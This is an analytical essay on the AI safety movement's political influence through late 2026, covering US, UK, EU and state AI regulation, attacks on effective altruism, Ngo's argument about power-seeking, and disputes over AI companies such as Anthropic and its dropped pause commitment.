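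Many people outside the movement also wanted an order. ChatGPT had made AI a national issue, and national security officials were already restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Civil rights groups and unions had pressed for action on discrimination and work, and the order covered both. The White House deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that Biden had grown more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. Biden would probably have issued some order without the movement. Its experts may have had more influence on the reporting rule for the largest models, which matched their concerns most closely.

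President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His administration kept the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to test models, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

### Britain and the European Union

In 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government in Britain set up a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI. Sunak chose Ian Hogarth to lead it, a technology investor who had published an essay two months earlier urging the world to slow the race to "God-like AI". The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and recruited researchers from AI companies and the safety field. Sunak had his own motives, including wanting Britain to lead in something after Brexit. He had also discussed the risks with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

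Labour won power in July 2024 and kept the institute. In February 2025 it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute cannot force a company to hand over a model or delay a release, and it may have survived partly because no company had much reason to fight it. In 2026 campaigners were still asking for the binding law that Labour had promised.

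The EU's AI Act grew out of an effort broader than the AI safety movement. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes 52 experts from universities, civil society and industry who advised the European Commission on trustworthy AI, and whose work was expected to inform the law. Most of them were not part of the movement. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as hiring. The Future of Life Institute lobbied for rules on general-purpose models too, and the release of ChatGPT then made it hard to defend leaving such rules out. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on these models in late 2023, partly to protect European start-ups, but the final act included them. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who warns about extinction, later helped lead the drafting of a code of practice for companies.

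In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules on high-risk uses by a year or more. It mostly kept the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, which matter most to the movement. Companies' duties under these rules began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

### The state bills

People in the movement worked more directly on state bills. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored California's SB 1047 with the youth group Encode Justice and an economic justice organisation. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down, and would have let the state's attorney general sue the developers. Hinton, Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress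 opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered the largest models regardless of how people used them.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended more transparency. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, followed much of their advice in SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Encode was again a sponsor, and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

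New York's RAISE Act took a similar path. AI safety groups supported it, and the legislature passed a version that would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The New York law gives companies only 72 hours to report a serious incident and takes effect in January 2027.

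SB 53 turned a private idea into public law. Safety researchers and company staff developed safety frameworks among themselves, companies adopted them voluntarily, and California then required large developers to publish them. The companies still decide most of what the frameworks contain. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) points out that companies designed them internally, without democratic deliberation, and that racial discrimination triggers no action under most of them. Requiring companies to publish their own plans does little to correct either problem.

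### Congress in 2026

The federal government could still undo the state laws. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, five months after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on them. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft House bill that would override state laws for three years.

*Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a 269-page bill that would freeze state laws on AI development and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026). *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt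 state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the bill would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. That could protect them from a future president, which an executive order cannot do.

By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a tougher draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, though it too would override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which could bring a federal standard and stricter oversight, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026).

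A power to block models would go much further than Biden's order did. The insiders would deserve only part of the credit, because by September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were giving loud public warnings and many voters were worried. They would also face a difficult choice if getting that power meant giving up SB 53 and RAISE. A strong federal law would cover every state, but a weak one could leave the movement with less than it has now.

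These cases also suggest that the rules that are fastest to make are often the least durable. Biden's order could be repealed as it was issued, with one signature. The two institutes survived under new names, but they have no power to stop a model release. The statutes took years to pass and lost some of their strongest provisions, but only a legislature, a court or a federal law can undo them.

### Do the conditions for influence still hold?

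Belfield used five conditions from Cross to judge whether AI experts would keep their influence. Enough has happened since 2020 to check his expectations.

| Condition for influence | Belfield's expectation in 2020 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and politically salient | Likely to continue, though the issue would become less new | Holds |
| Experts have access to decision-makers and can anticipate what others want | Access likely to continue | Holds in Congress, some states and Britain, but much weaker in the White House |
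| The field has respected data, and the experts' goals fit the norms of institutions | Data likely to improve | Better data on how models behave, but a clash with the Trump administration's aims |
| Experts act early in the debate or on technical details | Harder as the debate became more fixed and political | Mostly lost on the main questions, but still possible for audits and standards |
| Experts are credible and more united than their rivals | Unclear | Doubtful |

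Belfield was writing about AI researchers and campaigners in general, including Google employees who opposed military contracts, so his expectations fit the AI safety movement only loosely. The five conditions are also more useful as a checklist than as a tested theory, because Cross compiled them from other scholars' work and complains that most research in the area looks at single cases.

Belfield was right that the issue would become more political. Officials in 2023 badly needed somebody to explain advanced AI, and the movement had people ready to do it. By 2026 many others were offering explanations too. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that in September Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over". Public attention to an issue helps experts when officials are looking for advice,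 but it also attracts rivals with more money and better access. Cross cites critics who had warned that scholars too easily assume experts can reach the people in charge.

Cross also expects a cohesive community to be more persuasive, because officials who hear the same view from everyone assume it is a well-reasoned consensus. But if researchers have taken their views from the same few people, the consensus is weaker than it sounds. Some officials noticed this early. In December 2023, leaders of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to the agency that would house the new American institute, worried about how it would fund outside research, and complained that findings in AI safety were often self-referential.

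In 2024 a more favourable view was still plausible. Frazier (2024) argued in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that the community was hard to dismiss as insular because its members came from many countries and professions, and some worked on AI themselves. He also thought its early efforts, such as the open letter calling for a moratorium, had done nothing to slow the technology. Two years later, opponents avoided his first point by attacking effective altruism, a much narrower target than everyone who worries about AI.

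### Accusations from opposite sides

The distrust began well before Trump returned to office. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay for staff in the federal government.

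Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies immediately. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that its fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for their views. That may well be true, but even without screening, a programme known for its links to AI safety will attract people who care about it.

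Politico showed who paid the fellows and where they worked, but not that they changed a bill. Congress had still not passed a broad AI law three years later, so any distraction the fellows caused did not produce the kind of law that critics feared. Stretton's complaint does not depend on whether the fellows succeeded, because constituents are entitled to know that a donor with strong views on AI is paying the person who advises their legislator on it.

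The collapse of FTX had already given people a reason to doubt the network's motives. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had made a fortune saying he would give it away, and was convicted of fraud in 2023. His crimes are relevant to whether to trust people who seek money and influence for the good of humanity, though not to whether AI is dangerous. Opponents were still citing the connection in 2026, when the conservative commentator David Strom called Bankman-Fried the "spiritual (and financial) godfather" of Anthropic, in which FTX had invested.

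Some of the movement's own choices have added to the distrust. Manifund recently hired Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm and pleaded guilty to fraud. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) used the appointment to illustrate a complaint from the left that effective altruists increasingly give their money to one another. The hire damaged the reputation of a network whose critics already doubted its judgement about money, though giving someone a second chance may be admirable.

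Some people now avoid the effective altruism label. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, denies any link to the movement, although *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (eNCA, 2026) describes him as a key figure in its early days. Whatever the truth in his case, people who would lose influence by using the label have a reason to avoid it. Outsiders then find it harder to see who belongs to the network, and some will suspect that its members are hiding something.

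AI ethics scholars have a different complaint. Silva argues that the movement used political influence and money to turn governments away from present harms, especially harms to Black people. As evidence, Silva cites 69,290 papers at ten conferences, where the share on safety rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking the share on ethics. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

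These striking numbers partly reflect how Silva sorted the papers. Each paper could belong to only one field, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial harm would nearly always count as ethics. The 254 papers that focused on race are a better test, and only 3 of them described racial harm in the language of safety. This supports the claim that the two fields have separate ideas of harm, but showing that money or lobbying moved any government's attention would require evidence from budgets, staffing and legislation.

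The Trump administration's attacks came in September 2026, after several AI leaders had called for slower development. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said organisations linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation and would weaken America against China. These attacks are a clear case of discounting by funder, which lets an official dismiss a proposal without discussing it.

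Wang (2026), in the Stanford Review article *INVESTIGATION*, then alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown through political committees, charities, research groups and advocates. Most successful campaigns involve planning and shared funders, so the coordination itself is hardly a scandal. Hiding it would be more serious, and the movement has a harder time answering that charge because it uses groups that don't have to name their donors.

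The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wants to build human-level AI, made a similar charge against Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic that month, two months before his shares vested. More than 100 million people read Coxon's warning within a day. Goertzel argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon had feared AI long before he took the job and had timed his exit with help from his network. If so, people who thought he had suddenly changed his mind were misled. But Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems sincere, and giving up valuable shares is better evidence of sincerity than most public warnings come with.

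In 2023 critics accused the network of protecting AI companies from regulation, and in 2026 officials accused it of trying to use regulation to cripple the industry. These accounts of its purpose seem incompatible, but they relied on much the same facts: a few large donors, many linked organisations, and advisers whose funding most people had never heard of.

### Ngo's argument about power

Two years before the Trump administration's attacks, *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) offered a reason why good motives would not protect the movement. Ngo worked at OpenAI at the time.

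Ngo first claims that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, keeps some research secret, tries to shape the values of AI systems and favours people who share its concerns for jobs and grants. He thinks every effective group does some of this, but that the AI safety community does more than most because it focuses on results, feels great urgency and concentrates on elites. He does not mean that its members are selfish.

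Next, Ngo claims that people resist those who seem to be gaining power. Outsiders cannot easily check motives, and people who want power for themselves also give noble reasons, so it is sensible to judge a proposal partly by who would end up in charge. His examples of the resulting backlash include criticism of billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism, questions from AI ethics scholars about "whose values" AI will follow, and an accelerationist movement built around open-source AI. Such distrust would explain why critics with opposite theories of the network's purpose could object to the same grants.

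His last claim is that the stakes will rise, because people who take advanced AI seriously can gain positions now that will be far more powerful later. As others realise this, they will fight over those positions, and some will be extremely good at winning. A strategy of quietly getting the right people into the right jobs becomes harder once a president is paying attention. The events of 2026 fit this claim well.

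Ngo proposes two main remedies. The first is to pursue legitimacy through work such as informing the public or designing ways to stop AI from concentrating power, which looks much less like a bid for control than placing allies in government. The second is to care more about whether officials can handle a confusing crisis than whether they already agree with the movement, because capable officials will come to take the dangers seriously as these become more obvious.

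The second remedy would change how the movement chooses people. A fellowship that ranks applicants partly by whether they agree with its view of the risks favors people who are already worried. Horizon's stated policy of ignoring applicants' views is closer to what Ngo wants. But if the crucial decisions come before most competent officials have become worried, the movement will have given up its allies too early by following Ngo's advice.

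Ngo later added, as possibly his most important point, that people who believe it is their job to ensure AI goes well will try to control anyone who could spoil their plan. When others resist, the plan looks less safe, so the planners seek more control. He suggests they aim instead for contributions that would help if the rest of the world cooperated.

### Companies, parties and the limits of good manners

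One reply is that AI companies seek far more power than the movement does, and some readers found it odd that an OpenAI employee chose the company's critics as his example of people seeking power. According to Lazzaro, five of the biggest technology companies, including Google and Meta, together put almost $69 million into federal lobbying in 2022. That is about 24 times the cost of Open Philanthropy's fellowship that year, although the fellowship was only part of the movement's spending. Industry money also reaches think tanks. Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) reports that the Searchlight Institute, which has urged Democrats to regulate AI lightly, had an undisclosed board that included a major donor with a stake in Nvidia.

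Ngo accepts that companies are strongly power-seeking, but says that people already expect it of them. This answer is fair but incomplete. People don't expect Meta's lobbyists to be disinterested, so Meta loses little from their exposure. The movement would lose more, because it asks officials to trust its judgement on a danger they cannot see for themselves. But if the movement gives up influence and the companies don't, the rules will be weaker. Disclosing its funders and its advisers' salaries would probably reduce its influence less than withdrawing its advisers would.

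A later reviewer on LessWrong raised a different objection. The reviewer accepted Ngo's facts but thought he had greatly underestimated how hard polarisation would be to avoid. Americans now sort themselves into parties so thoroughly that, without electoral reform, any issue important enough to produce laws will probably divide them. Even with better manners, the movement would therefore face a trade-off between attracting enough public attention to get laws passed and attracting so much that one party turns against it.

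The timing of the administration's attacks supports the reviewer, since the attacks followed a burst of attention to AI rather than a new attempt by the movement to gain influence. The choice of target could support either side. Officials singled out effective altruism, which has wealthy donors and links to AI companies, as Ngo would expect. But Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, notes that 70 per cent of effective altruists lean left and that most are young, white, male and highly educated. A Republican administration might have attacked such a group no matter how politely the group behaved.

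Voters have so far divided less than politicians. The House draft had a sponsor from each party, and in the August focus groups conservatives and liberals both found the danger plausible. Forlini cites a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and reports that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign. One poll cannot show that the attacks backfired, especially when company leaders were issuing warnings at the same time. A better test would be to follow Republican voters for a year or two. If the reviewer is right, they should move towards their party's leaders as the issue becomes more important to them.

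## How ties to AI companies affect the movement's aims and credibility

Several of the company heads who warned about AI in 2026 had known the movement's arguments for a decade or more and had responded by starting companies to build the technology. Many outsiders find this hard to understand, and it has become one of the main reasons they give for distrusting both the companies and the movement.

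### How a warning can recruit builders

Anyone who warns that superintelligent AI could end the world is also saying that it is possible and would be enormously powerful. A listener may accept both claims but doubt that such AI would be hard to control. If he also expects somebody to build it whatever he does, and trusts himself more than his rivals, he has a reason to try to build it first.

Sam Altman reasoned much like this in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If AI was going to be developed anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Three months earlier he had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence,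 in a blog post that recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Musk had recommended the book to his Twitter followers in 2014. Transformer lists the book among the motives for founding OpenAI, which launched in December 2015.

Google's AI effort had links to the movement too. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In a 2011 interview published on LessWrong, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an important early investor in DeepMind, through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (AGI is AI that can do most of what people can). He credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded and playing a critical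 role in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the other evidence gives his claim some support.

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, traces Dario Amodei's worries about AI to October 2013, when he debated strategy with Yudkowsky and others in a conversation with a 62-page transcript. By 2017, Amodei and Paul Christiano made up OpenAI's entire technical safety team. Amodei feared that competing companies would neglect safety and hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

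Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei.

The movement's donors helped fund these companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, hoping to influence its approach to safety. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant announcement disclosed that he shared a house with Amodei and Christiano and was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who became worried about AI through Yudkowsky's essays, invested in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first funding round.

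Distrust among people worried about AI led them to start more AI companies. OpenAI's founders feared what Hassabis might do with AGI, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI. In March 2023, Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause and incorporated his own AI company, xAI. Fear was not the only motive. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he entered the field in 2014 because he thought AI would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research.

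### Did the founders make matters worse?

In one of McLean's interviews, AI safety researcher Daniel Filan made the best-known comparison, saying that if people "super concerned about climate change" had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong. The comparison captures how strange the situation looks, but a careful AI company can make a safer product and might discover safety methods that others copy, whereas a careful oil company sells much the same fuel as a careless one.

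Amodei relies on that possibility when he argues that Anthropic reduces the total risk from AI, including the risk from its rivals' models, through a "race to the top". He asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

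The main disagreement is over how much it accelerates the field, and neither Amodei's essay nor the critics' statement of November 2026 gives a number of years. People who blame the founders can point to GPT-3, the 2020 language model that convinced many companies to train much larger systems. Several future founders of Anthropic, including Amodei, worked on it at OpenAI. They can also point to ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 led Google's managers to declare a "code red" and rush out a competitor.

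People who think the technology was coming anyway can reply that Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017. Google had also built a chatbot before ChatGPT came out but was reluctant to release it. Some of OpenAI's best researchers would presumably have done similar work elsewhere, since co-founder Ilya Sutskever left Google to join OpenAI.

The time other companies took to catch up gives a rough idea of the acceleration. Huawei in China and Naver in South Korea announced language models of about GPT-3's size roughly a year after OpenAI did. But they already knew the approach worked and might have taken much longer without OpenAI's example, so a year is closer to a minimum than a best estimate for that one step. Adding up such gaps for every new model would be wrong, because Google or another company might have caught up at any point.

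Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. This suggests that founders worried about AI risk do sometimes give up a commercial advantage, but that one company's restraint delays the public release of such a system by only a few months when a rival is equally close to releasing one.

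The founders did more good than harm if their caution reduced the risk of catastrophe by more than their acceleration of AI increased it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that their caution lowers the risk by 5 percentage points and each lost year of preparation raises it by 2. They then reduced the risk overall if they brought advanced AI forward by less than two and a half years.

Amodei would probably say that a lost year does less harm if it comes early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but governments could also have used those years to work on laws and agreements. California needed two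 attempts to pass a modest transparency law, and an international agreement would take much longer.

Company records from before ChatGPT would help settle the argument, especially Google's plans for releasing its own chatbot. If Google intended to release one in 2023 anyway, the world lost months because OpenAI went first, but it lost much more time if Google's managers meant to keep theirs in the laboratory for years.

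### Are these companies more careful?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and Europe's Mistral. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had taken the top three places in the previous edition, in December 2025. These results are some evidence that founders who worry about safety run more careful companies. xAI is an exception, since its founder, Elon Musk, has warned about AI for longer than almost any other executive. The 2026 index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually abandoned bans on military uses of their models.

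A ranking of companies cannot show whether the world would be safer without the top-ranked ones. Amodei's account would have stronger support if rivals copied Anthropic's costly practices and kept them up. Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its own framework in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. This fits his account, although governments were asking for such policies at the time. In April 2025, however, OpenAI said it might lower its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which suggests that companies can also follow each other toward weaker safeguards.

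### What safety staff gain, and what they may not say

A safety researcher inside a company can study models that nobody outside has seen, and can change how the company trains them. The clearest success of this kind is also an example of safety work speeding up AI development. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Legg and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method in which people compare pairs of an AI system's attempts at a task. Researchers train a second model to predict which attempt people will prefer, then train the system to make attempts that this model scores highly. They meant the method as safety research, to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. It later helped turn language models that only continued a text into assistants like ChatGPT, which made them safer to use and much easier to sell.

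Safety staff have had less success when their requests conflicted with commercial plans. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 per cent of its available computing power, but it broke up the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In November 2023 OpenAI's board, two of whose members had links to effective altruism, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many were expecting to sell shares in the company at the time. Altman returned within five days.

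Anthropic's founders designed its governance to protect its mission, but this protection might fail. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors. However, all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve the trust, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over delaying a model. Employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, so many of them could lose a lot of money if a delay hurt the share price.

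Employees also have to keep company secrets, and some have signed promises not to criticise their employer. In 2024 the press reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign such a promise or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the reports. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on an effective altruist forum, says that Anthropic had hidden similar clauses in severance agreements and backed down only after the criticism of OpenAI. Citing former employees, the post accuses a co-founder of lying about how clear the clauses were.

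Non-disparagement clauses make even people who never signed one less credible, because an outsider who hears a safety researcher praise a company cannot tell whether that researcher was free to criticise it. People who resign are easier to believe, and Jacob Coxon's warning in September was probably taken more seriously because he had worked at Anthropic. Someone who thinks the companies are dangerous could therefore do some good by joining one and leaving publicly, but only if they are still willing to leave once they have money and friends there.

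### The charge of safetywashing

Critics call it "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing, when a company makes itself or its work look safer than it is. In research, this can mean presenting ordinary progress in AI as progress in safety. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues, several of them at the Center for AI Safety, proposed a way to detect it. They combined many models' scores on standard tests into a single measure of general capability, then checked how closely scores on each safety test tracked that measure. Many tracked it closely, so a company that trains a bigger model will tend to do better on those tests without doing any extra safety work.

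Critics also make the broader accusation that AI companies advertise their own fears. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, noted that within two weeks in June 2026 both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to go public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning that competition while telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still does not want the industry to regulate itself.

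Alexander argues that the warnings about AI are not a corporate plot, because Amodei was giving them years before he had a company and people with no stake in one are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The warnings can also hurt a company's business. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors its stance on safety could bring "political backlash" or disproportionate regulation. Companies list even remote risks in such filings, but the backlash had already begun with the Trump administration's attacks.

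Alexander's evidence of sincerity is convincing, but it does less to answer the charge of safetywashing, because a sincere founder can still lead investors, employees and the public to think the company is safer than it is. Comparing the company's promises with its actions is a better way to judge that charge.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Under its original responsible scaling policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Many people in the movement welcomed the policy. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano wrote that such policies made a pause more likely if safeguards fell behind. He also warned that voluntary promises could not replace regulation, since some companies would probably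 never make them.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment. An executive said it made little sense to keep one "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for a safety roadmap and published risk reports, with rules for external review. Outsiders may learn more from these measures than from the old policy, but the measures don't specify in advance what would make the company stop.

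Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He admitted that people could easily have thought the policy was more binding. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* had got that impression from Anthropic staff, who in almost every conversation had called the policy an explicit commitment and asked to be held to it. Yudkowsky said he had never believed in the policy, but a reader quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where he had said so beforehand.

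The company's reason has some force, because if one developer stops and the others continue, the world may get the same models from less careful people. But the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development encourages companies to loosen them further. The reason also weakened during the year. By September, in Karpf's judgement, Anthropic was leading the race, so it could no longer say that its competitors were blazing ahead, only that they were close behind.

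### The November statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself has called dangerous, using "safety branding" to attract investors and employees, quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026). Four of Anthropic's founders, including both Amodeis, had signed the Center's 2023 statement on extinction risk (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement*, 2025).

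The first charge is hard to dismiss, though Amodei denies that a race to the top means rushing to build AI before anyone else. The word "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy on its website the day it took effect. The company's lobbying record is mixed. It asked California to remove some of SB 1047's enforcement powers but later endorsed SB 53.

The signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement include the leaders of MIRI, ControlAI, PauseAI and Humans in Control, along with Nobel laureates and AI ethicists. Some other signatories want less caution about AI. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to accelerate it, and Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes open models. *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, saying that the signatories disagree on "almost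 everything" but recognise the danger of a company that sees its own dominance as the greater good. Such a varied list is impressive as a protest against concentrated power, but it offers little guidance on what to do next, since some signatories would stop Anthropic and others would help its competitors.

Anthropic replies that it is still showing that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially. A spokesperson told Nolan that it remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and not to bend to business or political pressure. This sounds like the kind of unilateral commitment the company gave up in February, but he stated no threshold, so outsiders cannot tell when he has broken it. Anthropic has also begun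 giving independent evaluators access like that of its employees. Their findings will be better evidence than any promise if they can publish criticism freely.

The two sides disagree partly because they use different standards. Anthropic compares itself with its rivals, and may well be more careful than most of them. The signatories ask whether anyone should build such systems under present conditions, and even the most careful company could fail that standard.

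### What the split does to trust

The movement could gain credibility from an open break with AI companies. Critics have long said that it serves the companies' interests, and *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes accounts accusing people who warn about AI of trying to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. This accusation is harder to believe about people who tell investors, the day before a record share sale, that Anthropic is unsafe. Johnston is not neutral, since he runs a group that monitors AI companies and signed the statement. But criticising Anthropic could cost the movement money, because many of its fundraisers are waiting for donations from the company's employees. These expected donations also make the break incomplete, since a group that depends on donated Anthropic shares will find it difficult to convince a sceptic that it is independent.

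Anthropic probably has more to lose. Approval from safety researchers helped it recruit staff and reassure officials, but some of those researchers now criticize it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. The damage will be smaller among people who never trusted the movement, and some investors may take the criticism as a sign that the company will not let safety delay its products.

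Anthropic and its critics in the movement could also both lose credibility if the public hears only that they disagree, since visible disagreement among experts usually lowers trust. They agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic and differ over who should build it and how fast, but a short news report can easily obscure this. Nobody seems to have measured the effect. Researchers could show randomly chosen groups the same warning from Amodei, from a critic of Anthropic, or from both with their disagreement explained, and then ask how much each group believes the danger is real and trusts each speaker. Conservatives' responses would be especially interesting, because quotations from company heads failed to persuade them in the focus groups of July 2026.

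## How public campaigns and coalitions put pressure on politicians

An organisation that breaks with the AI companies loses some of its access to the people who run them, so it needs another way to influence what the companies do. The obvious alternative is to appeal to voters. Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, but politicians can safely ignore that view as long as people vote based on other issues.

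### From opinion to votes

Political scientists use "latent opinion" for views that people hold without thinking much about them or acting on them. Before such a view can change a law, the issue usually has to matter enough to some people to influence their votes. An organised group then has to turn the view into a specific demand, such as support for a particular bill, and tell voters which politicians met it. Politicians also have to expect a reward for agreeing or a punishment for refusing.

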